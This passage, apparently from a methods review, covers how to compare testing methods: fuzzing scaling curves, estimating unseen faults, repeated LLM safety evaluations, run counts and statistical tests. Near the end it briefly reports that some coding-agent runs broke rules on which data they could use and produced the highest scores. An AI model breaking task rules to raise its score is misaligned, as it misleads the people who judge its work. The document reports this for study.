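The first of these results follows from the study's design. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the time of every discovery by the number of machines, so 512 machines were bound to repeat a six-hour run in under a minute. The measurements support the other result, about the shape of the curve. For LibFuzzer, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation on nearly every benchmark and program.

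AFL's results were less regular. On three of its six programs, exponentially more machines didn't produce even a steady increase in the number of new inputs AFL kept. In the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code than eight. On libxml2 the curve unexpectedly turned upwards, so Böhme and Falk continued those runs for three months and found two straight stretches. A tester who extrapolated from the first stretch would have made too low a prediction.

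The logarithm comes from how the faults' probabilities are spread. A tester with ten times as many samples can expect to find faults up to ten times rarer. If about as many faults occur once in 10,000 to 100,000 samples as once in 1,000 to 10,000, each tenfold increase in samples adds a similar number of new faults. Böhme and Falk reproduced the pattern in a simulation with faults spread this way. The pattern disappears if all faults are equally likely, because most of them then turn up at around the same time.

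They illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical case. Google's fuzzers have stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines, and a month on 100 times as many machines turns up five critical ones. After Google fixes them, an attacker with another 100 times as many, or 250 million machines, would find at most five more. (The paper puts an attacker's chance of finding a new bug with only twice Google's 2.5 million machines at about 15% or less. But five bugs per hundredfold increase is an average of 0.75 per doubling, so the chance should be closer to a half.)

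These figures assume that every machine immediately shares what it learns with the others. In a preliminary test, 32 copies of a fuzzer that learns, run without sharing their discoveries, scaled little better than 32 copies of one that doesn't learn. Thirty-two short runs are therefore a poor substitute for one run that is 32 times as long.

The result applies to running the same fuzzer faster, so a better testing method can still find more than a few extra bugs. Cornelius Aschermann, one of several practitioners whose reactions Böhme and Falk quote, pointed out that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed and that a better fuzzer can make it orders of magnitude easier to find. A method like that changes the shape of the curve, so its horizontal ratio may be 2 at one target and 1,000 at another.

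### Estimating what testing has missed

Böhme treats faults as species and so can use methods that ecologists developed to estimate how much of a habitat they haven't seen. These methods mainly use rare discoveries to estimate how much is left to find. If a biologist has caught every species many times, there are probably few left to find, but if half the species have turned up only once, there are probably many more.

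The number of faults seen exactly once gives an estimate of the chance that the next sample will reveal a new one:

1. After n random samples, a fault with probability pᵢ is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n, and the next sample reveals it with probability pᵢ. The chance of a new fault is therefore the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n over all faults.
2. In n + 1 samples, the same fault turns up exactly once with probability (n + 1) × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n.
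3. The expected number of faults seen exactly once is therefore n + 1 times the chance in step 1. Dividing the observed number by the number of samples gives an estimate of that chance.

Suppose 1,000 random samples from the driving pool include 20 failures: 13 from heavy rain, four from the second fault, two from the third and one from the fourth. Only one fault appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next sample will reveal a new fault is 1 in 1,000. That estimate is exactly right here, because the six unseen faults cause ten failures among the 10,000 scenarios. But it is based on a single fault, so it could easily have been zero or twice as high.

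The number of unseen faults is much harder to estimate. A common formula from ecology adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of species seen, where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Here it gives an estimate of 4.5 faults in total, but there are actually ten. Five of the ten affect only one scenario each, and 1,000 samples contain almost no information about faults that rare.

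Böhme's method can also produce an estimate when testing has found no failures. The tester counts every kind of behaviour as a species, for instance each path an input can take through the program. A first crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour of any kind. For random testing the 3/n bound is usually tighter, because more than three paths will normally have turned up only once.

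Fuzzers such as AFL don't sample at random, since they build new inputs from earlier ones that did something interesting. Böhme still tested the estimates on AFL, fuzzing six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and found that the estimates became more accurate as the runs got longer. But an estimate from such a run applies to the inputs this fuzzer would generate next, so it doesn't give the chance that a user will run into something new.

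### Prompts that fail only occasionally

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that passes once may fail later. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) looked at how many such prompts a short evaluation misses. They gave 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They collected five responses to each prompt and then 150 more in a separate run.

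| | Qwen, 5 responses | Qwen, 150 responses | Gemma, 5 responses | Gemma, 150 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that were unsafe | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

Five responses per prompt were enough to measure the overall failure rate. For Qwen, a longer run with 30 times as many responses produced 30 times as many failures but only twice as many failing prompts, so the short run had missed half of them. Of the 4,923 prompts that passed all five times, 790 (16%) failed at least once in the longer run.

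The count of failing prompts is more sensitive to judging errors than the rate is, because a single misjudged response is enough to add a prompt to the count. The judge was another language model, which agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200 responses. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 at random, about 14% of perfectly safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 tries. Only 3.8% of Gemma's apparently safe prompts did, so the rate of such errors must have been lower than one in 1,000 for Gemma, but some of Qwen's 790 failing prompts may be judging errors.

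Collecting 150 responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor on the results of the short run. It ranked the prompts that had passed all five times by how likely they were to fail, based on their wording and meaning. Among the top 10% for Qwen, 40.8% failed in the longer run, which is 2.54 times the average for all the prompts that had passed (95% interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, the ratio was 1.87, with a wider interval (1.34 to 2.36) because the top 10% contained only 40 failing prompts.

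These ratios are the same whether read vertically or horizontally because the random baseline is a straight line. Each prompt counts once, so testing a random 10% of the prompts finds 10% of the failing ones on average. The predictor's top 10% contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures, and a tester choosing at random would have to test about 25.4% of the prompts to find as many.

The ratios look less impressive for the evaluation as a whole. The short run had already found 771 of Qwen's failing prompts. Testing the predictor's top 10% adds 201, for a total of 972, while testing a random 10% would add about 79, for a total of 850. Using the predictor therefore finds 14% more failing prompts overall than random selection.

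Much simpler rankings also did nearly as well. Choosing the prompts most similar to those that had already failed gave a ratio of 2.40 for Qwen. One reported ratio on a smaller benchmark was 4.98, but it comes from finding one of only two hidden failures.

### Drawing a curve from a completed pool

A tester who has run every case in a pool can calculate the learning curve of random testing without running anything again. If P of the T tests passed, then C(P, k) of the C(T, k) ways to choose k tests contain only passes. The chance that k randomly chosen tests include at least one failure is therefore 1 − C(P, k)/C(T, k). This hypergeometric formula applies when no test is chosen more than once.

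In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) used it to check whether their benchmark had enough tests. The benchmark asks language models to translate programming problems into formal specifications, then tests whether each specification accepts and rejects what it should. If a faulty specification passes 95 of 100 tests, ten randomly chosen tests have a 42% chance of exposing it, and 50 have a 97% chance. For most types of test, the curves were almost flat after a few dozen tests.

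Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they have enough tests to catch most of the failures that tests of these types can reveal. But their calculation covers only specifications that failed at least one existing test. It therefore leaves out any mistake that none of the tests exposes, and every curve has to reach 100% once the whole pool of tests is used.

To get a curve of different faults, the tester applies the formula to each fault separately and adds up the results. If a fault causes m failures, the probability that a random sample of k scenarios includes at least one of them is 1 − C(T − m, k)/C(T, k). The sum is 4.4 faults for 1,000 of the 10,000 driving scenarios, and ten for all 10,000. It is an average over every possible order of testing, so it doesn't depend on the order in which the developer ran the scenarios. The formula doesn't work for a guided method, which bases each choice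 on earlier results, so the developer has to replay the method on the recorded outcomes instead.

For a method that ranks the whole pool, the equivalent is a retention-recall curve. Retention is the number of top-ranked cases the tester keeps, and recall is the share of all failures that these cases contain. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) used such curves at Waymo to compare ways of finding near-accidents in 44,911 simulated stretches of driving. They measure retention in multiples of the number of failures, so a retention of 1 in the driving pool would mean 200 scenarios, and a perfect ranking would reach 100% recall at that point. At a retention of 5, or 1,000 scenarios, random selection has a recall of 10%, so no method can do more than 10 times better. In Waymo's data only 1% of the cases count as failures,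 so random selection has a recall of 5% at the same retention and the limit is 20 times.

After training on a budget of 50 full evaluations, the Waymo method's top-ranked cases had a recall of 80% at a retention of 5. The paper's headline claim of ten times as many failures comes from a different test with the same budget. In that test, the team drew cases at random, favoring higher-ranked ones, so that they could also get a usable estimate of the failure rate. Recall was 51%, against 4.8% for random testing, so they missed more than a third of the failures they could have found by taking the top-ranked cases.

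Sinha and colleagues note that calculating the curve requires running every case in the full simulator, which isn't practical during normal development. The curve also counts failures rather than faults, so in the driving pool, a method that ranked all the heavy-rain scenarios first would reach 60% recall after finding only one of the ten faults.

### When the curves cross

Suppose a guided method triggers the three most common faults in the driving pool ten times as often as random testing does, but never triggers the other seven. After 10 samples, the guided method has found 1.2 faults on average and random testing has found 0.2. After 100 samples, the averages are 2.9 and 1.4. Random testing catches up at about 400 samples, and after 1,000 it has found 4.3 faults to the guided method's 3. The vertical ratio is therefore 6.4 at 10 samples, 2.0 at 100 and 0.7 at 1,000. There is no horizontal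 ratio for a target of four faults, because the guided method can't find more than three.

Böhme defines a fuzzer's efficiency as the number of species it discovers per input, and its effectiveness as the number it could ever discover. A method can be much more efficient than random testing but much less effective, so a single ratio at one budget can't show both properties.

In practice, too, the ranking of methods can change with the budget. In Hazimeh and colleagues' comparison of fuzzers, MOPT-AFL overtook honggfuzz when the runs were extended from one day to seven. In robotics, *ObjView-Bench* (2026) compares methods for choosing where a robot should look next, and their ranking changes with the number of views allowed. If a study publishes the whole curve, readers can compare the methods at their own budget. If two curves cross, it may be best to start with the method that is faster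 early on and switch to the other when the first finds few new failures.

### The failure rate after repair

Finding more faults doesn't always lead to a safer system. One method might find the five rarest faults in the driving pool while another finds only the heavy-rain fault. Repairing the five rare faults lowers the failure rate from 2% to 1.95%, while repairing the heavy-rain fault lowers it to 0.8%.

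Frankl and colleagues proposed judging testing methods by the failure rate that remains after the developer has repaired everything the tests exposed. For random testing, the expected rate is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n, since each fault contributes pᵢ if it is still there. (This is the same sum as the chance that the next sample will reveal a new fault, so the number of faults seen exactly once can be used to estimate it.) The table compares random testing with an invented method that also fails on 2% of its samples, but spreads those failures evenly over the ten faults:

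| Samples | Faults found, random | Faults found, even | Failure rate after repair, random | Failure rate after repair, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.98% | 1.64% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 0.15% | 0.27% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 10 | 0.02% | practically 0 |

With 1,000 samples, the even method finds twice as many faults as random testing but leaves a system that fails almost twice as often. Random testing tends to first find the faults that cause the most failures. It is worse at finding rare faults, so the even method does better with 10,000 samples.

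Real faults can differ in frequency far more than these do. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use on average. Repairing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year. Repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many. (An earlier paper that Zhao co-wrote gives the share of 5,000-year faults as over 60%. The argument works with either figure.)

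That earlier paper, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Testers often divide driving into categories of scenario and test each category equally. Where the faults are determines whether this produces a safer car than random testing. Suppose testers split 1,000 tests equally among 20 categories, so each gets 50, and a single fault makes the car fail in 2% of the scenarios in one category.

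If that category makes up 1% of ordinary driving, random testing runs only about 10 tests in it and misses the fault 82% of the time, compared with 36% for equal testing. If the category makes up 30% of driving, random testing runs about 300 tests in it and misses the fault only 0.2% of the time, while equal testing still misses it 36% of the time. Equal testing does better when the category makes up less than 1/20 of driving and worse when it makes up more. The fault causes 30 times as many failures on the road when it is in the common category, so in this example equal testing does worse where the fault matters most.

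All these comparisons assume that each repair removes the whole fault and adds no new one. They also treat every failure as equally bad, as Frankl and colleagues acknowledge. A rare fault that kills a pedestrian may deserve attention before a common one that makes the car brake too hard. The developer can account for severity by multiplying each fault's frequency by the harm it does, or by calculating a separate failure rate for the most serious failures.

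## How many independent runs a comparison needs

Two runs of the same method on the same system will usually give different results, whichever measure the tester uses. Arcuri and Briand's *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (2011) gives the example of three runs of random testing that find their first failure after 24, 2 and 274 samples. The average is 100, but none of the runs was close to that. Arcuri and Briand also looked at 16 papers from 2009 that used randomised methods. Half relied on a single run, and only five used any statistical test.

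### What chance alone produces

Suppose the driving developer compares random testing with itself, believing that one of the two methods is new. Each gets n runs, and the developer averages the number of samples each method needed to find a first failure. Because these waits are geometric, we can work out how far apart the averages will be by imagining a race between the methods, A and B:

1. Random testing has no memory, so n runs placed end to end are equivalent to one long run that stops at its nth failure. The average wait is the length of that long run divided by n.
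2. Let A draw r samples for every sample that B draws. A's average is more than r times B's exactly when B reaches its nth failure first.
3. Both methods fail at the same rate per sample, so each new failure belongs to A with probability r/(r + 1).
4. B wins the race exactly when A has at most n − 1 of the first 2n − 1 failures. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this, and doubling it covers the case where B has the larger average.

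With five runs each and r = 2, A must have at most four of the first nine failures, although each has a two-thirds chance of being A's. The probability is 14.5%. In 29% of comparisons, then, one of two identical methods will look at least twice as fast as the other. (The calculation is exact only for very rare failures, but at 2% the error is small. Statisticians get the same answer from the F distribution with 2n and 2n degrees of freedom.)

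| Runs per method | Factor that identical methods exceed in one comparison in twenty | Chance that they differ at least twofold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 67% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 42% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 29% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 30 | 1.7 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1.3 | practically 0 |

The same factors give the margin of error for a measured gain if the waits of both methods follow a geometric distribution. With five runs of each method, a measured tenfold gain has a 95% confidence interval of 2.7-fold to 37-fold. With 30 runs of each, the interval is 6-fold to 17-fold.

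We can also ask how many runs it takes to detect a real difference. The next table gives the number that leaves an 80% chance of measuring a gain too large for luck to produce in more than one comparison in twenty:

| True efficiency ratio | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 1.5 | 96 |
| 1.2 | about 470 |

Large gains therefore take few runs to confirm. A tester who claims a hundredfold gain needs a handful of runs to show that some gain exists, but many more to show that the gain is hundredfold rather than fortyfold.

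The waits of guided methods can vary less than those of random testing, or much more. On one of the programs that Chen and colleagues tested, the waits of adaptive random testing had a standard deviation of about 70% of their mean. With five runs each, two copies of a method like that would differ by a factor of more than about 2.4 in one comparison in twenty, compared with 3.7 for random testing. A method that either succeeds quickly or gets stuck can vary far more than random testing, in which case the figures in both tables are too optimistic.

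### The Mann-Whitney test

The Mann-Whitney test is the usual way to check whether a difference could be due to chance, and it uses only the order of the results. The tester ranks the runs of both methods together from lowest to highest and looks at how evenly the two methods are mixed. If the methods were identical, every arrangement would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of arrangements at least as lopsided as the observed one, and by convention a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

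With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the two methods. In the two most lopsided, all of one method's runs rank ahead of all of the other's. The two-sided p-value, which allows for a difference in either direction, therefore can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. The minimum falls to 0.029 with four runs per method (70 arrangements) and to 0.008 with five (252 arrangements).

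In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) imagine running two fuzzers three times each. One reaches 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 parts of a program's code, and the other reaches 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. Nobody would attribute this difference to chance, but three runs each are too few for the test to show significance. One remedy is to run the method that needs less compute more times. With three runs of a compute-heavy guided method and ten of random testing, there are 286 arrangements, so the minimum p-value falls to 0.007.

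The better-known t-test compares averages and would give a significant result here even with three runs each, but it assumes that the results roughly follow a bell curve. The number of samples needed to find a first failure doesn't follow one. In random testing, the first failure is more likely to come on the first sample than on any other particular sample. Arcuri and Briand recommend the Mann-Whitney test for this reason.

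The test also works when some runs end without finding a failure, as long as all runs had the same budget. In the earlier example of five runs per method, each with a budget of 50 samples, the guided method found its first failure after 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 samples. Random testing took 8, 17 and 39 samples, and two of its runs found nothing. Those two runs tie for last place, however long they would have taken. When each guided run is compared with each random run, the guided run is faster in every pair but one (9 samples against 8), and the p-value is 0.016. Fisher's exact test, the usual test for success rates, doesn't take into account how quickly the runs succeeded. It compares five successes out of five with three out of five and gives a p-value of 0.44.

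The Mann-Whitney test compares the order of results, so it can favour a different method than a t-test, which compares averages. For example, a method that always takes 42 samples has a lower average than random testing, which averages 50 on the driving pool. But random testing takes fewer than 42 samples 56% of the time. With enough runs, the t-test would favour the first method and the Mann-Whitney test would favour random testing. The t-test suits a tester who wants to use fewer samples in total over many searches, while the Mann-Whitney test suits one who wants the better chance of finishing sooner in a single search.

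### Significance and the size of a gain

A low p-value is evidence that two methods differ, but it doesn't show by how much. Arcuri and Briand point out that two different algorithms are very unlikely to have exactly the same distribution of results, so a tester with enough runs can nearly always reach significance. With 10,000 runs per method, a 5% improvement in the time to a first failure would be significant about nine times in ten.

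They recommend also reporting the effect size A12, the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage. In the example with five runs each, guided runs win 24 of the 25 pairings, so A12 is 0.96. Statistical software can calculate A12 from ranks with the formula (R/m − (m + 1)/2)/n, where R is the sum of the first method's ranks in the combined list, and m and n are the numbers of runs of the first and second methods. The random runs have ranks 5, 7, 8, 9.5 and 9.5, so R is 39, and (39/5 − 3)/5 is again 0.96.

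A12 isn't an efficiency ratio either. If the waits of both methods are geometric and one method is k times faster, A12 is k/(k + 1). It is 0.67 for a twofold gain, 0.91 for a tenfold gain and 0.99 for a hundredfold gain, so it hardly distinguishes large gains from very large ones. When results vary little between runs, even a small gain can give an A12 of 1. In the example from Schloegel and colleagues, A12 is 1, but the better fuzzer reaches only 21% more code. A tester who reports both the ratio and A12 tells readers how large the gain is and how reliably it appears.

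The number of runs determines how high A12 has to be before the Mann-Whitney test finds a significant difference. The last column below gives the gain that would typically produce that value if the waits are geometric:

| Runs per method | Lowest possible p-value | Lowest significant A12 | Corresponding gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | none | none |
| 4 | 0.029 | 1.00 | no finite gain |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.92 | 12 times |
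| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.77 | 3.3 times |
| 30 | practically 0 | 0.65 | 1.8 times |

Finding no significant difference with five runs per method is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. One could easily be three times as fast as the other.

### How fuzzing researchers count runs

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, read 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzers. Seventeen didn't give the number of runs, which Klees and colleagues take to mean a single run. To check whether luck evens out over a long run, so that one is enough, they tested the fuzzer AFL and a modified version, AFLFast, with at least 30 runs of 24 hours each in most settings.

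Results varied so much by chance that comparing one run of each tool could mislead. On the program nm, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, so those two runs alone would have favored AFL. But the medians of 30 runs were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. On the video program FFmpeg, AFL's best run found about 550 crashing inputs and AFLFast's worst found about 150, although the two tools' medians were nearly the same.

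Thirty runs weren't always enough. On gif2png, an image converter, AFLFast found a median of 51 crashing inputs and AFL found 39, but the difference was not significant. A significant result also holds only for the time budget tested. With a different set of starting files for nm, AFLFast was ahead after 6 hours with a p-value below 10⁻¹³, and adding runs of that length would only have made that result more certain. After 24 hours, however, AFL was ahead, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

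*My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues, 2021) examined how the number of runs affects a ranking. It compared AFL, several of its variants and three fuzzers built on its code, using 42 programs that each contain one known fault. After 10 runs on each program, AFL++ was slightly ahead of AFL and FairFuzz, which were clearly ahead of AFLFast. After 30 runs, AFL++ had a clearer lead, and AFLFast was level with the other two. Luck may not explain all of this change, because the ranking relies on significance tests, and more runs make more of the differences significant.

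Paaßen and colleagues advise testers with limited computing time to increase the number of runs before increasing their length, though they also found that runs under 8 hours could give misleading results. More runs can't make up for a poor choice of programs. When the team recalculated the ranking from random subsets of 15 programs, FairFuzz came second to last with some subsets, and the best-performing fuzzer changed with others.

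Researchers have been slow to change their practice. Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023. In 55% of them, at least one experiment had fewer than 10 runs per fuzzer. Of the 150 papers, 63% used no statistical test, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, such as a standard deviation, and only 10% reported A12. The Mann-Whitney test was used with five runs or fewer in 15% of the papers, and with so few runs it detects only very large differences.

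### When five runs are enough

A more recent study, *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this advice. It compared nine fuzzers on 18 programs. Cutting the runs from 20 to 5 changed some individual scores slightly but did not change the relative differences between the fuzzers or the conclusions about them.

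Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Paaßen and colleagues timed how long a fuzzer took to find a single fault, so each run produced one event. Xu and colleagues divided the number of bugs found in 72 hours by the number of inputs tried, so each run averaged over a huge number of inputs.

In the driving pool, the wait for a first failure has a standard deviation of 99% of its mean between random runs, compared with 7% for the number of failures in 10,000 samples (returning each scenario to the pool after use). If a developer runs two identical methods five times each and compares their waits for a first failure, the results will differ by more than a factor of 3.7 in one comparison in twenty. Comparing failure counts instead lowers that factor to 1.09.

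A long run can replace many short ones only if the method keeps moving on from where it started. In Xu and colleagues' theory, the error in a fuzzer's estimated bug rate shrinks with the square root of the run's length, but more slowly if the fuzzer lingers among similar inputs. If the fuzzer gets permanently trapped, a longer run may not help at all. The method described earlier that settles on one region of the pool is trapped like this, so its yield is either 25% or zero, however long the run. With five runs, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all give the same yield and the developer never notices the problem.

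The fuzzers in the 2026 study also differed more from each other than those Paaßen and colleagues compared, which were close relatives. The nine in the 2026 study include LibFuzzer and Honggfuzz, which don't share AFL's code. Five runs can separate methods that are far apart on a measure that varies little between runs, but a tester can't know in advance whether they are. It makes sense to do a few runs of each method first, measure the spread and then decide how many more to do.

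### Planning the number of runs

When results roughly follow a bell curve, a tester can estimate the number of runs needed from the standard deviation between runs, s, and the difference they want to detect, d. The difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, d must be 2.8 times that standard deviation (1.96 for significance at the 5% level, plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Each method therefore needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

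Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. By the rule, a standard deviation of 1.5 points means that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, which matches their own analysis. They warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

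Those scores are averages over 500 tasks, which evens out much of the luck. Scores on a single task can vary more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, describes one task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, tested coding agents on a single task, improving a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the AUC, here the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. They ran each of six combinations of agent software and language model 52 times. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. With three runs of each combination, comparisons picked the weaker one 28% to 44% of the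 time. The researchers estimate that telling the combinations apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

Some evaluations vary less between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and software tools, repeated its full evaluation three times for two models. The standard deviations were 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points, and the order of the models didn't change. Variation this small is reassuring if the models are several points apart. But three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. When the measured value is 1.2, the true value could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to more than 7.

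### Four hundred runs against one target

Many safety tests of AI models end in success or failure, so testers compare success rates. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models each attempt the same simulated break-in 100 times. The models fully succeeded in 85, 61, 56 and 25 of their runs. According to a survey that Erdem cites, earlier studies of this kind typically used 1 to 10 runs per model.

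Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. With 30 runs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that succeeds 75% of the time from one that succeeds 35%. For smaller differences, such as 85% versus 61%, Erdem recommends closer to 100 runs, which reduces the margin to 10 points. A minimum of 30 is therefore reasonable for screening but too low for ranking models that perform similarly.

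The study also shows that runs can easily stop being independent. An overloaded service cut short 39 of the 100 runs of Claude Sonnet 4. On one part of the test, the model succeeded in 84% of the runs in the first half of the seven-hour session and 54% in the second half. An earlier draft of the paper had mistaken the outages for refusals by the model. If another model had been tested only when the service was working well, the comparison would partly have measured the service's reliability. Alternating between methods throughout the session spreads such problems across all the methods.

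### Responses and runs

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly gave four language models the same 90 or so safety prompts. In an earlier calibration with one model, the estimated failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt, and further responses added little precision.

This is not a recommendation of 20 to 50 runs, because the estimate that settled is an average over many prompts. With 20 responses to each of 90 prompts, it uses 1,800 responses, and at a failure rate of 5% its typical error is at most about 10% of the rate. For a single prompt with the same failure rate, even 50 responses contain only 2.5 failures on average, and the typical error is about 60% of the rate. Extra responses to the same 90 prompts also can't show how the model would do on a different set.

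Broadwater treats the responses as independent but warns that shared conditions, such as the state of the service, could make the results look more precise than they are. The problem is much greater when a search method chooses each prompt based on earlier responses. If such a method collects 1,800 responses in one search, they count as a single run.

### Ratio of means and mean of ratios

After the runs, the tester has to combine their results into one number. Suppose three runs of a guided method find 8, 8 and 8 failures, and three runs of the baseline with the same budget find 1, 4 and 7. The averages are 8 and 4, so the ratio of means is 2. If the tester instead calculates a ratio for each pair of runs, the ratios are 8, 2 and 1.14, and their mean is 3.7.

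The mean of ratios is higher because one unlucky baseline run, with a single failure, contributes a ratio of 8. This effect can make one method look better than another even when the two are identical. If both have runs that find 1, 4 and 7 failures, the average ratio over all nine pairings is 1.86, whichever method is in the numerator. If any baseline run finds no failures, the mean of ratios is undefined. For runs on the same system, the ratio of means is the better choice, since it compares the total failures each method would find over many runs.

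It can mislead when the tester combines results from different systems. Arcuri and Briand imagine two programs. On the first, method A needs 100 samples to find a failure and method B needs 1. On the second, A needs 100,000 and B needs 200,000. The overall verdict depends entirely on how the tester averages:

| Way of averaging | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratio of the total samples | A needs half as many as B |
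| Mean of B's samples divided by A's | No difference |
| Mean of A's samples divided by B's | A needs 50 times as many as B |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | A needs 7 times as many as B |

The second program dominates the totals because it needs many more samples. The geometric mean (here the square root of the product of the two ratios) is usually the best single summary, because it gives both programs equal weight and favors the same method whichever one is in the numerator. But no average shows that A is far slower on one program and twice as fast on the other. With only a few systems, listing the ratio for each is better.

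### Average learning curves

Averaging learning curves can produce a curve that resembles none of the runs. The method that settles on one region of the pool finds either about 100 failures in 400 samples or none, but its average curve rises steadily to 50 failures. This makes the method look dependable, with a yield of 12.5%.

A median curve can hide just as much. On gif2png, AFL's median number of crashing inputs was still zero after 13 hours, but nearly half of the runs could have found some by then.

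A band around the curve shows the spread, but the tester has to explain what the band represents. Klees and colleagues draw two around each median curve. The inner band is a 95% confidence interval for the median, and the outer one runs from the worst result to the best. With 30 runs of the region-settling method, the confidence interval for the average at 400 samples would be about 32 to 68 failures, and 300 runs would narrow it to about 44 to 56. None of the runs would end inside either interval. A developer who wants to know which method is better on average needs the confidence interval, but one who can do only a single run needs the spread of individual results, which doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows.

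### Reporting the best run

Some testers do several runs and report only the best, which makes any method with variable results look better. The effect grows with the number of runs. On the driving pool, random testing needs 50 samples on average to find a first failure, but the best of five runs needs only about 10, and the best of 30 needs about 2. A developer who compared the best of five random runs with the average random run would see a nearly fivefold speedup, even though both used the same method.

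*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after looking at the results. Using the best run can be fair if the tester intends to do several runs each time and counts the samples used by all of them. For example, five random runs in parallel find a first failure after about 10 rounds, but each round uses five samples, so the total is still about 50 samples.

Keeping the best run also makes sense when the tester can use the result. In the flight-delay study, choosing the best of three improved programs, after rejecting any that broke the task's rules, raised the typical AUC by 0.0081 on data that the agents had never seen. Switching to a larger language model raised the average by a similar amount, 0.0091. If a study reported the best of three for one model and the average for another, the gain from selection could therefore look like the gain from a better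 model.

Selection also favours runs that succeed for the wrong reason. Ten of the 312 runs in the main part of that study broke the rules on which data the agents could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. The highest score was 0.8293, while the highest from a run that followed the rules was 0.7695. Excluding the ten runs hardly changed the differences between the averages. A search for failures has the same weakness if its check for failure is sometimes wrong, because the run with the most recorded failures may be the one that found the most cases the check wrongly counts as failures.

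## Whether two methods were compared on equal terms

More runs reduce the effect of luck, but they can't correct a comparison that favours one method in every run. The tester may have left out some of the resources that method used or compared it with a weak alternative. Even when the resources are equal and the alternative is strong, miscounting failures can change which method appears more efficient.

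### Set-up costs and the break-even point

A guided method often needs data, training or analysis before its first counted sample. Suppose this set-up takes effort S, each guided sample then takes effort c, and each baseline sample takes effort b. If the guided method reaches a goal in n samples and the baseline needs m, the guided method takes less total effort only when its saving on samples, bm − cn, is greater than S.

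Suppose each of the driving developer's simulations takes one minute. The guided method needs another minute to choose each scenario, and the developer spent 2,000 minutes beforehand training it on an older version of the driving system. At a yield of 20%, it finds a failure every five samples, or every ten minutes. Random testing takes 50 minutes per failure. The guided method therefore saves 40 minutes per failure and makes up for the 2,000 minutes of training after 50 failures. The table uses the guided method's earlier results of 100 failures in 500 samples, 160 in 2,000 and 200 in 10,000.

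| Failures wanted | Random testing (minutes) | Guided method with set-up (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,010 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 500 | 2,100 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1.7 |
| 160 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 22,000 | 0.5 |

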